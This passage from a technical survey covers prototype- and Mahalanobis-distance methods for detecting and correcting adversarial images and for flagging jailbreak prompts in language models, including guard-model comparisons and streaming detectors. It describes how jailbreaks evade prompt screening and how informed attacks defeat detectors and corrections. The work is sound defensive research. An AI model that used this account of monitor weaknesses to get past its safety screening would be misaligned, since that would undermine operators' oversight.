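Precision is also high partly because half of the test inputs were attacks. The original detector flagged or misclassified 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images (260 of 5,000) and 44% of the clean Tiny-ImageNet images (2,206 of 5,000), a rate few services could tolerate.

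Li and Shoukry point out that frequent disagreement between measures can even be a sign of weakness. The version with the highest recall on Tiny-ImageNet combines three measures, but it classified only about 15% of images correctly under attack. They suggest that the attack pushes embeddings into a region where each measure's prediction is nearly random, so the three rarely agree on the same wrong class.

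An attacker who knows the method would try to satisfy both measures at once. Li and Shoukry built such an attack by optimising KL divergence and the count together. They plot its effect on individual coordinates and on the distances to the prototypes, and argue that the two measures constrain it. But they report no detection rate for it, so their tests don't show how often such an attacker would succeed.

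### Finding the reason for a flag

An operator can tell from the distance that an input is unusual, but not what is unusual about it. Breaking the distance down by embedding coordinate gives a partial answer. For the input at (2.5, 1.5), almost all of the squared Mahalanobis distance to class A comes from the first coordinate. This breakdown is harder to use in a real network, because a coordinate may have no obvious meaning and correlated coordinates share their contributions.

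Prototypical concept-based explanations, which Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2023, build prototypes from contributions to a decision instead of from activations. For each image, concept relevance propagation works backwards from the class score and divides it among the units of a chosen layer, which gives each unit's contribution. People can interpret a unit by looking at the image regions for which it is most relevant, such as feathers or a long neck.

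The method then groups these lists within each class by fitting a mixture of Gaussians. The centre of each group is a prototype for one typical way the network recognises the class. Like the other detectors, the method flags outliers, which here are new images whose contributions are improbable under the mixture. Subtracting the nearest prototype from an image's contributions also shows which units the network used more or less than usual.

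A detector might flag a photograph of an ostrich behind a fence. If units that respond to wire mesh contribute much more than they do in the nearest ostrich prototype, the difference suggests that the fence caused the flag. The label may still be correct, and the operator can accept it. But if many training photographs of ostriches also contain fences, the mixture may include a prototype in which the fence counts as evidence for the class. The detector would then not flag the image, and someone would have to inspect the prototypes to notice that the network had learned to rely on fences.

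## Flagging harmful prompts and altered images in language models

Chatbot operators can use the same distances to catch harmful prompts before the model answers them. The two classes are then safe and harmful prompts. Harmful prompts include jailbreaks, which are worded to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Many services screen prompts with a guard model, a separate language model trained for the purpose, but this takes extra memory and computing time. Prototypes add much less of both, because the chatbot has to compute the activations anyway.

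### Two broad classes

The usual embedding is the hidden state of the prompt's last token, meaning the activations that one layer produces for that token. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, also tried averaging over all the tokens, which lowered their detector's F1 score by 1.7 to 3.3 points on four models. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags.)

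A single mean describes harmful or safe prompts poorly because each class is varied. Harmful prompts range from fraud to hate speech, and safe prompts cover everything else, whereas photographs of ostriches have much in common. The mean also depends on who collected the examples, since nobody can sample every kind of harmless request. The detector's errors were correspondingly uneven across topics. On one test set it misclassified 24% of the prompts about stereotypes and discrimination with all four models, but none of those about cyberattacks or violence.

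Wide classes matter less if the detector compares the two distances instead of checking whether either is small. With a pooled covariance, the comparison is linear in the embedding, and variation that adds the same amount to both distances cancels. However, like softmax probabilities, the comparison does not show when an input is far from both classes, such as the one at (2.5, 1.5) in the running example.

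A detector that uses the distance to only one centroid has no second distance to cancel noise in the first. *SCARCE* (2026) measured Mahalanobis distance to a centroid of failures in the hidden states of Llama Guard, a guard model, and found almost no separation. In 56 of the 64 directions, the variance was so small that an artificial minimum largely determined its value, so inverting the covariance mostly amplified noise. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a detector that fits many clusters to safe prompts alone, to allow for the variety among them. Mahalanobis distance did worse than simpler distances on most of the larger models it tested. Each cluster had its own covariance matrix, which left fewer examples to estimate each one.

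### Prototypes from several layers

The choice of layer is harder for prompts than for photographs. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that jailbreaks tend to lie closer to malicious prompts in shallow layers, which mostly reflect individual words and phrases, but closer to harmless prompts in deep layers, which represent the prompt as a whole. The most useful layers also differ between models, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues found them in the middle of Mistral but near the end of OLMo2.

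Their method, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), runs labelled prompts through the chatbot once and records the last token's vector in every layer. For each layer $l$ it computes the mean of the safe prompts, the mean of the harmful ones and a pooled covariance. The two squared distances $d_l^2$ of a new prompt then give a probability of harm, on the assumption that the classes are Gaussian and equally common:

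$$P_l = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\tfrac12\,[\,d_l^2(\text{harm})-d_l^2(\text{safe})\,]\big)}$$

(The paper's formula leaves out a minus sign, so as printed it would favour the more distant class.) The final score is $\sigma(\sum_l w_l P_l)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits the weights $w_l$ to the same labelled prompts, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. The best results came from a small subset of the layers.

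With Llama 8B, Euclidean distance in the last layer had an average F1 of 77.2. Mahalanobis distance raised this to 86.3, and adding other layers raised it to 88.3. The best single layer, chosen from the test results, reached 87.4. Combining layers therefore helps mainly because the operator does not have to know in advance which layer to use.

The training prompts came from WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial requests. With Llama 8B, F1 was 82.7 after training on 100 prompts, 86.2 after 1,000 and 88.1 after the full set. A thousand prompts are too few to determine the covariance of hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, so the method uses an estimator that, like shrinkage, makes the covariance matrix invertible.

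Because the comparison is linear, the detector can store a few vectors per layer instead of the covariance matrix. The vectors for all 32 layers of Llama 8B take up about 768 kilobytes, whereas a guard model typically needs 16 gigabytes. The check took 0.2 milliseconds, while the model took 39.5 milliseconds to process a 256-token prompt.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared MLPM with dedicated guard models on eight sets of prompts:

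| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| MLPM on OLMo2 7B | 90.2 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 |
| MLPM on Llama 8B | 88.3 |
| MLPM on Mistral 7B | 87.6 |
| MLPM on Qwen3 8B | 86.0 |
| Granite Guardian | 85.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.6 |
| Flagging every prompt | 70.8 |

Among models of this size, only the OLMo2 version beat WildGuard, the strongest guard model. The scores in the last row follow from the make-up of the test sets. Two of them contain only harmful prompts, and a third has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so flagging everything scores at least 95 on all three. MLPM flagged only about 1% of prompts in seven collections of everyday questions, code and mathematics, which is better evidence for it than high scores on those three sets.

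In a test of the whole system, Llama refused every prompt that MLPM flagged. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 36.2% to 15.5%, while the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 2.5% to 5.9%.

Seven of the eight test sets came from outside the training collection, so the averages partly measure how well the method transfers to new data. But transfer depends heavily on the training data. With Mistral, MLPM caught 98% of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when trained on WildGuardMix, but only 52% when trained on ToxicChat, a collection of real user queries.

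### Class means and trained boundaries on unfamiliar prompts

Classifiers trained on hidden states can fail much more badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on the last token's hidden state. These were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training, but with Llama 8B and one set of harmful training prompts, the classifier recognised only 29% of HarmBench prompts as harmful.

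Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by replacing the harmful content of prompts but keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers correctly accepted only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions. Paraphrasing the harmless versions brought accuracy back above 90% in most of the retested cases. The classifiers had evidently relied more on typical phrasing than on harmful meaning.

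Class means may pick up some of the same cues, but they seem to depend less on a particular mixture of prompts. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested this on nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks. In every layer they computed three margins, each positive if the prompt looks safe. The first is the prompt's Euclidean distance to the harmful mean minus its distance to the safe mean. The second is the same difference in average cosine distance to the eight nearest training prompts of each class. The third is the score of a linear boundary trained by logistic regression.

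They summarised each margin's course through the layers in 13 numbers and combined the resulting 39 with a further logistic regression. Seven of the 13 describe the margin's level, such as its final value and the share of layers in which it is negative. Two describe movement towards the harmful side between layers, and four describe the shape of the path. Movement and shape added very little to level. On familiar benchmarks, the AUROC was 95.4% with level alone and 95.5% with all the numbers, compared with 90.0% for movement alone and 85.1% for shape alone.

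To test on unfamiliar data, Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, repeating this for each benchmark. They had also picked in advance three difficult benchmarks of real user queries and prompts labelled by people.

| Margin | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, held out (all seven) | AUROC, held out (difficult three) | Harmful prompts caught at 5% false alarms (difficult three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
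| Class means | 88.3% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 37.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.2% | 87.4% | 78.9% | 20.2% |
| Linear boundary | 95.0% | 88.2% | 82.5% | 33.8% |
| All three | 95.5% | 89.8% | 82.1% | 29.1% |

Class means performed clearly worst on familiar data and best on the difficult held-out benchmarks. The gap between safe and harmful prompts, measured relative to the spread within each class, explains this result. With the linear boundary, the gap fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the difficult held-out ones, while with class means it fell only from 1.05 to 0.96. A trained boundary uses any features that separate its training examples, including some that are absent from other benchmarks.

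The advantage of class means is small, however, and varies between benchmarks. Sim and Park also tried projecting each prompt onto the line between the two class means. This gave a higher AUROC than linear boundaries on ToxicChat (87.7% against 79.9%) but a lower one on DoNotAnswer (86.8% against 93.3%). Even the best margin missed more than 60% of harmful prompts on the difficult benchmarks when it flagged 5% of safe ones.

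In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) found a similarly small advantage with several prototypes per class. They fine-tuned a separate sentence encoder to pull prompts of the same class together, then clustered the harmful and harmless examples separately to form the prototypes. Their detector compares a prompt's cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype with its distance to the nearest harmless one. They trained on each of four datasets and tested on the other three. Across these 12 combinations, the prototypes were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a classifier trained on the same embeddings.

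### Following an answer as the model writes it

A jailbreak prompt can hide its purpose, but the harmful content still has to appear in the answer. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states of successful jailbreaks often looked harmless at the end of the prompt and moved towards the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. This shift happened almost immediately in Vicuna 7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B.

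Their detector computes a mean and a covariance for each class from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions. It does this in eight layers, after reducing the hidden states to 64 dimensions. For each new token, the risk in a layer is the Mahalanobis distance to the harmless mean minus the distance to the malicious one. The detector smooths this risk over eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and averages it across the layers to get $\bar r_t$. It then updates a running score:

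$$p_t = 0.2\,\bar r_t + 0.8\,p_{t-1}$$

If $\bar r_t$ jumps from zero to a steady value, the score reaches 59% of that value after four tokens and 89% after ten. A single odd token therefore has little effect. When the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a judge, normally the same language model with special instructions, reads the prompt and the partial answer. If the judge finds the answer unsafe, generation stops. Otherwise the score returns to zero and the model continues.

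Liu and colleagues tested four models against 12 families of jailbreak, using 100 harmful requests. With the detector, the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer fell from 52% to 2% on Llama 2 and from 75% to 10% on Mistral. Qwen3Guard, a guard model that checked only the prompts, allowed 7% and 9% respectively. For most families, the detector intervened after 18 to 33 tokens, so a service that displays answers as they are written would already have shown part of the answer.

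The system needs the judge to keep false alarms low. On Vicuna, stopping every answer that crossed the threshold added 18.4 percentage points to the false-alarm rate on harmless requests, while the full system added only 1.0. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores from harmless answers, but a long answer has many chances to cross it, and more than half of the harmless test requests were chosen because they touch on sensitive subjects. The prototypes mainly save time, because the system uses them to determine when to call the judge. Calling the judge every 40 tokens without measuring distances gave the same false-alarm rate as the full system, but added 750 milliseconds per answer instead of 190.

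The class means were computed from plain instructions, without examples from any jailbreak family. The jailbreaks used to choose the layers shared no prompts or templates with the test set. But the harmless requests came from only two collections, and Liu and colleagues warn that specialised fields such as medicine or law may need new reference data.

### Altered images

Models that read images as well as text are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which can make them describe something not in the picture. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) compares two ways to detect such images with Qwen2.5-VL, a three-billion-parameter model. The baseline averages the embeddings of clean images into one prototype and those of attacked images into another, then classifies a new image by its cosine similarity to each.

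The alternative, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 64 of 32,768. SAEgis picks the 256 features whose average activity rises most from clean to attacked images, then counts how many of them a new image activates. The strongest version of each detector combined three layers. The target rate of false alarms on clean images was 2%.

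The prototypes did slightly better than SAEgis on familiar kinds of image, with an average F1 of 98.0 against 97.3. When the training and test images came from different collections, the prototypes' average F1 fell to 82.2, while SAEgis reached 94.4. The prototypes still caught almost every attack, but they flagged many clean images. In one test, with medical images for training and everyday photographs for testing, they flagged 95 of 100 clean images, while SAEgis flagged 10. A change of subject can evidently move an embedding as far towards the "attacked" prototype as an attack does.

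A change of attack affected detection less, provided that the detector used several layers. With prototypes from one layer, trained on an older attack, the baseline caught only 4 of 100 images altered by a newer attack. With three layers it caught all 100, and SAEgis caught 99. Sparse features therefore had an advantage only on new kinds of image, and each autoencoder needed 500,000 training images, while the prototypes needed only 800 clean images and 100 attacked ones.

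## Correcting representations that have drifted

Correction methods are designed to recover the right label for a drifted input by changing the embedding, the input or the network before the final decision, whereas a detector can only reject the input.

### Moving towards the assigned prototype

The obvious correction moves the embedding part of the way to the prototype of its assigned class $c$:

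$$h_t = (1-t)\,h + t\,\mu_c,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Moving an embedding $h$ straight toward the prototype of its assigned class never changes its label under the Euclidean nearest-prototype rule. Let A be the assigned class and B any other class. The embedding is nearer to A's prototype than to B's when $\|h-\mu_B\|^2-\|h-\mu_A\|^2$ is positive. This difference is linear in $h$, so it changes at a constant rate along the path. It is positive at the start, because A is the assigned class, and at the end, where it equals the squared distance between the two prototypes, so it is positive all the way along. Geometrically, the path stays inside the region nearest to A's prototype because that region is convex and contains the prototype.

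In the running example, the input at (2.5, 1.5) starts with a difference of 2, and the difference at A's prototype is 25. Moving the embedding halfway to the prototype, to (3.75, 1.25), raises the difference to 13.5 and the softmax probability of A from 88% to more than 99.999%. The predicted label was already A, so if the input belongs to B, the network is still wrong and is now almost certain of its answer. The move also reduces the squared Mahalanobis distance to A from 12.7 to 3.2, so a detector with a threshold of 5 would reject the original embedding but accept the corrected one.

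The argument also holds for Mahalanobis distance with a pooled covariance and for cosine similarity, because their comparisons between classes are linear too. It holds for several prototypes per class if the embedding moves towards the nearest one. It can fail when the final classifier uses a different rule from the one that picked the prototype. For this input, B is the nearest prototype by Mahalanobis distance, and moving halfway to B gives (1.75, 2.75), which a Euclidean classifier assigns to B instead of A. The argument can also fail when the correction is applied in an earlier layer, since the later layers can turn a straight path into a curve that crosses a class boundary. In both cases the label can change, but the new label isn't guaranteed to be right.

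Croce, Gowal and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tested a defence that alters pixels to raise the network's confidence in whichever class it has already chosen. As Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, point out, this cannot change the decision. The defence's inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 79.2% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. An attack that uses only the predicted labels brought it down to 66.6%, exactly what the same network scored without the defence. The apparent gain came from very high confidence almost everywhere, which gives attacks that rely on confidence scores or gradients little to work with. (Lee and colleagues' pixel step does not need to change the label, because they use it only to score inputs.)

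Moving a representation away from its assigned class can change the label. That is enough with two classes, but with more it may produce a different error. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) attacks each adversarial example a second time to push it out of its assigned class, and shows one example that ended up in a third class lying between the wrong class and the original one. A useful correction needs evidence about the true class from a source other than the drifted embedding and its nearest prototype.

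### Agreement among altered copies

One source of evidence is the image itself, slightly altered. An adversarial perturbation depends on the exact position of pixels, so a flip or a small rotation tends to weaken it while leaving the content recognisable. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, use this to correct the image embeddings of CLIP, which classifies images by their similarity to text prototypes. They make five copies of each image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, and average the copies' embeddings to get $\bar v$. The correction moves the original embedding towards this average and well past it:

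$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,(\bar v-h),\qquad \alpha=7$$

(The formulas printed in *ATAC* subtract in the opposite order, which would move the embedding away from the copies and is probably a slip. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, give the form above for a similar method.)

Suppose the input at (2.5, 1.5) is an attacked member of B, and its copies average (2.4, 1.6). That average is still slightly nearer to A, so classifying it would repeat the error. Moving seven times as far from the input in the same direction reaches (1.8, 2.2), which is clearly nearer to B. The convexity argument does not apply because the prototypes are used only to classify the result, not to choose the direction.

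A gate controls whether the correction is applied. It measures the cosine similarity between each copy's displacement and the average displacement, and allows the correction if the mean of the five similarities exceeds 0.85. Five mutually perpendicular displacements of equal length would give a mean of 0.45. The displacements are usually scattered for clean images but tend to point the same way for attacked ones.

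On 13 image datasets, with an attack budget of 4/255, the correction raised CLIP's average robust accuracy from 0.1% to 80.9%. The best earlier method in the comparison, which adjusts the text prompts for each image, reached 33.1%. But the corrected network classified only 60.2% of clean images correctly, so it apparently did better on attacked images than on clean ones.

Su and Balogh suspected that the attacks were giving away the answer. An ordinary untargeted attack uses the true label and pushes the embedding directly away from it, so reversing the push leads back to the right class. They tested this by changing the attack, using six datasets:

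| Attack | Robust accuracy with the correction |
|---|---|
| Untargeted, budget 4/255 | 81.4% |
| Untargeted, budget 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| Untargeted, stopped at the first error | 54.1% |
| Maximum change in the embedding, no label used | 37.5% |
| Aimed at a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |

An attack with a budget of 127.5/255 can turn every image the same uniform grey, and a classifier can then do no better than give every image the same answer. An accuracy of 88.7% at that budget means the attack used was far from the worst case.

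They also designed two informed attacks and ran them on a partly different set of six datasets. One keeps the displacements scattered so that the gate stays closed, and it cut robust accuracy from 76.7% to 24.3%. The other opens the gate and searches for a perturbation that still causes an error after the correction, and it left robust accuracy at 7.2%. Both attacks took only ten steps, and a longer search might reduce accuracy further.

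In a test on five datasets, robust accuracy was 76.6% with flipped and rotated copies, but 2.7% with copies whose colours had been changed. The step size made little difference once it reached about 3, because the method scales the result to unit length.

Malik and colleagues think the strength of the correction should vary between inputs. Their method averages the embeddings of copies of the input with random noise added. More noise moves the average further from the original embedding and so produces a larger correction. With a fixed noise level, the correction is too weak for strong attacks or too strong for mild ones, and the defender doesn't know which kind to expect.

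They therefore estimate the required strength from the input's reaction to noise. If $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$ are the distances that the embedding moves under weak and strong noise, the method computes

$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},\qquad \sigma = 0.03+0.042\,r$$

and uses $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the noise in the copies. An embedding that moves by 0.2 under weak noise and 0.5 under strong noise has $r=1.5$, which gives $\sigma=0.093$. Attacked images often have a high $r$ because their embeddings barely react to weak noise but move a long way under strong noise. Robust accuracy stayed at about 60% for budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, averaged over 12 datasets. These attacks targeted CLIP without its defence, however, so they leave open how the method would hold up against an informed attacker.

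### A model of clean activations

Drifted representations can also be corrected using the pattern that clean activations follow regardless of class as a reference. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP with a backdoor, a technique borrowed from attackers. A backdoor is a hidden association that makes a network give a chosen response whenever a certain trigger appears. The defender plants one whose trigger is the typical effect of an attack.

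They first ran 1,000 ImageNet images and attacked versions of them through the network and averaged the change in activations in the sixth layer. From this average they kept only the part that lies in directions where clean activations are weak, which gives a trigger direction $t$. They chose a response direction $y$ in a similar way, so that clean images rarely produce it. A single edit to the layer's weight matrix $W$ then connects the two:

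$$W' = W + \frac{y\,t^\top}{\|t\|^2}$$

An activation equal to $t$ now adds $y$ to the layer's output, and an activation perpendicular to $t$ adds nothing. The method flags an image when its output along $y$ exceeds a threshold.

The correction changes the pixels of flagged images in three small steps, within a limit of 4/255. Two steps move the image's embedding away from its current position. The third moves the sixth-layer activations back towards the main directions of variation in clean images. None of these steps uses class information. CLIP's text prototypes are used only at the end, to classify the altered image.

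Over 16 datasets with an attack budget of 1/255, average robust accuracy rose from 1.0% to 52.3%. Most of the improvement came from the steps that move away. Pulling activations back towards the clean pattern gave only 22.3% by itself, which suggests that a reference without class information can make an embedding look normal without correcting its label. Robust accuracy was lower against a more thorough attack with a budget of 4/255, at 35.3% on general objects and 8.2% on scenes.

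Wang and colleagues tested an attack designed to cause an error and suppress the backdoor's response at the same time. On ImageNet it lowered robust accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. The attack accounts for the edited network and the detector but not the three correction steps, so it is only a partial test of the defence.

An older defence, close-loop control (2021), shows how much that omission can matter. It adds small corrections to the activations in each layer to bring them closer to a low-dimensional model of clean activations. Croce and colleagues rebuilt it for CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 34.5% at a budget of 2/255 when the attack ignored the defence. Its inventors had argued that attacking the whole system was infeasible because the corrections come from an optimisation that is hard to differentiate. When Croce and colleagues approximated the gradient by treating the finished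 corrections as constants, robust accuracy fell to 5.6%.

### Pairs of clean and corrupted images

For accidental corruption such as noise or fog, the defender can simulate the corruption in advance and learn to undo it. Bian, Luo and colleagues do this with a method called ClassReST (*Beyond Domain Alignment*, 2026). They start from a weakness in DOCO, an existing method for adapting a network to corrupted images without labels. DOCO adjusts the network until the mean and standard deviation of the new embeddings match those of the training data, while trying to preserve the similarities between images.

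A constructed example shows that this need not restore the labels. Four classes have their prototypes at (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and each clean embedding lies exactly on its own prototype. Suppose corruption reverses the sign of every embedding. If each class has the same number of images, the overall mean and standard deviation stay the same, as does the cosine similarity between any two images. Each embedding now lies on the prototype of the opposite class, so every label is wrong. But its distance to the nearest prototype is still zero, so no score based on that distance could detect the change.

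The example proves that such a failure is possible, but not that real corruption causes it in this form. Bian and colleagues found a milder version in practice. On a stream of corrupted ImageNet pictures, DOCO's objective improved at all 27 points where they checked it, but the correct class's score fell relative to a competing class's score in 51.9% of 865 records of individual images.

ClassReST trains a small network $R$ on labelled pairs, each consisting of a clean image and a corrupted copy. In a vision transformer, which represents an image as a set of vectors for small square patches, it corrects the patch vectors $P$ after the third block:

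$$P' = P+\alpha R(P)$$

The remaining blocks then process the corrected patches as usual. Training rewards predicting the right label and matching the gaps between the clean image's score for the correct class and its scores for the strongest competing classes. The method uses no class prototypes. Because the correction comes early in the network, it can move an image from one class to another.

Bian and colleagues found that switching on the correction, with everything else held fixed, raised accuracy on known classes by 5.5 percentage points on average. In a separate test, they compared corrections of equal size but different directions. Accuracy was 65.0% with the learned correction, 61.1% with a random one and 51.0% with the learned one reversed. Rearranging the learned correction among the patches gave 63.3%, so its position in the image matters too. All these experiments used noise,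 blur, fog and similar corruption, and none included an adversarial attack. Training on known kinds of corruption gives no particular reason to expect protection from a perturbation designed against the correcting network.

### Adapting the network through confident matches

Only one of these methods uses prototypes to steer the correction, and they are part prototypes rather than class means. Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoTTA*, adapt networks of the ProtoPNet family, which compare pieces of an image with learned examples such as a bird's head. Their method changes the network itself as new images arrive, in the following order:

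1. The network classifies a batch of images and records each image's similarity to the prototypes, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. A filter keeps only images whose best similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. For each remaining image, the method takes the prototypes of the predicted class and computes $-s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)$ for each similarity $s$. This quantity is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1.
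4. One gradient step reduces the weighted total by adjusting the normalisation layers and a few other parameters, such as the biases in the attention layers.

A similarity of 0.8 therefore moves towards 1 and one of 0.3 towards 0. For a single image, this mostly reinforces the network's existing prediction, much like moving an embedding towards its assigned prototype. But all images share the adjusted parameters, so clear images can change how the network processes unclear ones, which can change the labels it assigns them.

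On photographs of 200 bird species with 13 kinds of corruption, adaptation raised accuracy from 51.9% to 60.1%. The strongest competing method, which adapts the network through its class probabilities and needs about 2,000 training images, reached 58.9%. Adapting on every image, without the filter, gave only 56.3%. Adjusting all the parameters instead of a selected few gave 51.9%, the same as with no adaptation.

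The benefit of prototypes was less clear elsewhere. On corrupted images of prostate tissue, Abootorabi and colleagues raised accuracy from 31.6% to 55.2%, but a method without prototypes reached 55.7%. On product reviews with typing errors, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 81.3%.

They did not test adversarial attacks. The filter accepts confident matches, and an attacker can produce confident matches to the wrong class. Hoffmann and colleagues had already shown that imperceptible noise can make a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach. If such images passed the filter, the update would strengthen the false match for every later image.

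### Clean inputs and running time

Any correction strong enough to fix a wrong label can also change a right one. The loss of clean accuracy depends largely on the threshold that determines which images are corrected. In Su and Balogh's tests, correction with a threshold of 0.85 reduced average clean accuracy from 62.6% to 60.2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 or less caused many clean images to be corrected and made clean accuracy extremely low. Raising it protects clean images but leaves more attacked ones uncorrected.

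Wang and colleagues set their threshold so that 5% of clean calibration images exceed it. Accuracy on clean images fell from 63.6% to 61.1% on average, and by 6.4 points on photographs of cars. Mildly attacked images are particularly hard to separate from clean ones. Malik and colleagues found that the values of $r$ for the two groups overlap, so their gate adds a second signal, the change in class probabilities after a weak spatial transformation of the image.

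ClassReST applies its correction to every image, with no gate to select which ones to correct. The known-class images were all corrupted, and among them the correction fixed 2,274 of 12,324 wrong predictions and made 745 correct predictions wrong.

Whether a small loss on clean images is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. *ATAC* loses 2.4 percentage points on clean images and gains 80.8 on images attacked in the ordinary way. If all errors count equally, it produces more correct answers once attacks make up about 3% of inputs. Against the stronger informed attack, the gain is only about 7 points and the average clean loss on those six datasets is 2.9 points, so the threshold rises to about 29%. A service where a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake could accept the clean loss at lower attack rates.

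The gate also affects running time. *ATAC* needs all five copies before it can decide whether to correct an image, so it took 18.4 milliseconds for every image, clean or attacked, compared with 3.6 for plain CLIP. *Backdoor as Probe* runs its detector during the normal pass through the network. On different hardware, it took 3.75 milliseconds for a clean image and 57.4 for an attacked one, compared with 3.37 for plain CLIP. If nearly all the images were attacked, such a service would therefore run about fifteen times slower, even if the defence corrected every one. ProtoTTA ran at 96% of the original network's speed on the bird photographs and 75% on the tissue images. These slowdowns are modest for defences that compute a correction for each input. Croce and colleagues examined nine such defences, which multiplied the running time by between 2 and 518. Four of them made an already robust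 network easier to attack.

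## Training networks with prototypes as targets

Most of the defences described so far use an already trained network. A defender who can retrain the network can also pull each class's embeddings into a tight cluster and keep the prototypes far apart. In the running example, the prototypes are 5 apart, so an attack on an input whose embedding lies exactly at the prototype (5,1) must move that embedding by at least 2.5 to change the label. Doubling the distance between the prototypes would raise this minimum to 5, which would make the attack harder as long as training did not also increase how far attacks can move embeddings.

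### Fixed or learned prototypes

The simplest way to pull a class's embeddings together is to penalise the squared distance between each embedding and its class prototype. If the prototypes follow the embeddings, however, the network can reduce this penalty to zero by mapping every input to the same point. The centre loss, which Yandong Wen and colleagues introduced for face recognition in 2016, must therefore be combined with the ordinary softmax loss, which keeps the classes apart.

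Choosing the prototypes before training and never moving them also rules out the useless solution. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, do this with their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss:

$$L_{\text{fixed}}(x,y) = \tfrac12\,\|h(x)-\mu_y\|^2$$

The prototypes $\mu_c$ are constants, so only the encoder $h$ learns. The alternative is to learn the prototypes along with the encoder and add a term that pushes them apart. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, use the prototype conformity loss, which for $C$ classes is

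$$L_{\text{learned}}(x,y) = \|h-\mu_y\|^2-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\ne y}\Big(\|h-\mu_c\|^2+\|\mu_y-\mu_c\|^2\Big)$$

For the input at (2.5, 1.5) with label A, the fixed loss is 6.5/2 = 3.25 and the learned loss is 6.5 − (8.5 + 25) = −27.

Fixed prototypes give the designer full control over the spacing, but they don't reflect similarities between classes, so a network has to place cats as far from dogs as from lorries. Pang and colleagues suggest arranging the prototypes in a tree for datasets with related classes, but they don't test this. Learned prototypes can adapt to such similarities, but the loss has to balance attraction and repulsion.

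The prototype conformity loss, as printed, does not strike that balance for the embeddings. The terms in $\|h\|^2$ cancel when the squares are expanded, so a gradient step would move every embedding of a class in the same direction wherever it lies, away from the average of the other prototypes. In the running example, embeddings from A would move in the direction (8, −6), even one at (9, −2) that is already past its prototype. Because every embedding in the class gets the same push, it cannot draw them together.

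### The Max-Mahalanobis centre defence

Pang and colleagues give all their prototypes the same length and make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. Two prototypes then lie at opposite ends of a line, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. Ordinary networks approach the same arrangement through neural collapse. The prototypes have length 10, so any two of the ten are 14.9 apart. The network classifies by the nearest-prototype rule.

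They drop the softmax during training because its loss can fall when an embedding moves away from the other classes' prototypes, even if it also moves away from its own. In the running example, the squared distances to the two prototypes differ by 25 for an embedding at A's prototype and by 75 for one at (9, −2), so the softmax loss is lower at (9, −2). The squared-distance loss is zero at A's prototype and 12.5 at (9, −2), so minimising it moves the embedding back towards the prototype.

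The argument that prototype targets improve robustness builds on earlier theoretical work, which found that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an ordinary one. The reasoning is that packing embeddings densely around the prototypes gives each example enough neighbours for the network to learn from. But this makes the examples dense only in embedding space, while the images, which the attacker changes, stay as far apart as before.

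The experiments looked promising. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with several losses and attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss | 92.9% | 3.6% |
| Softmax and centre loss | 92.8% | 4.3% |
| Fixed prototypes in random directions | 92.3% | 18.4% |
| Fixed prototypes, evenly spread | 92.7% | 24.8% |

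Most of the apparent gain came from the squared-distance loss, and spacing the prototypes evenly added 6.4 percentage points. The method needed little extra computation and barely reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under the same attack rose from 7.4% to 21.9%.

### Why the standard attack had failed

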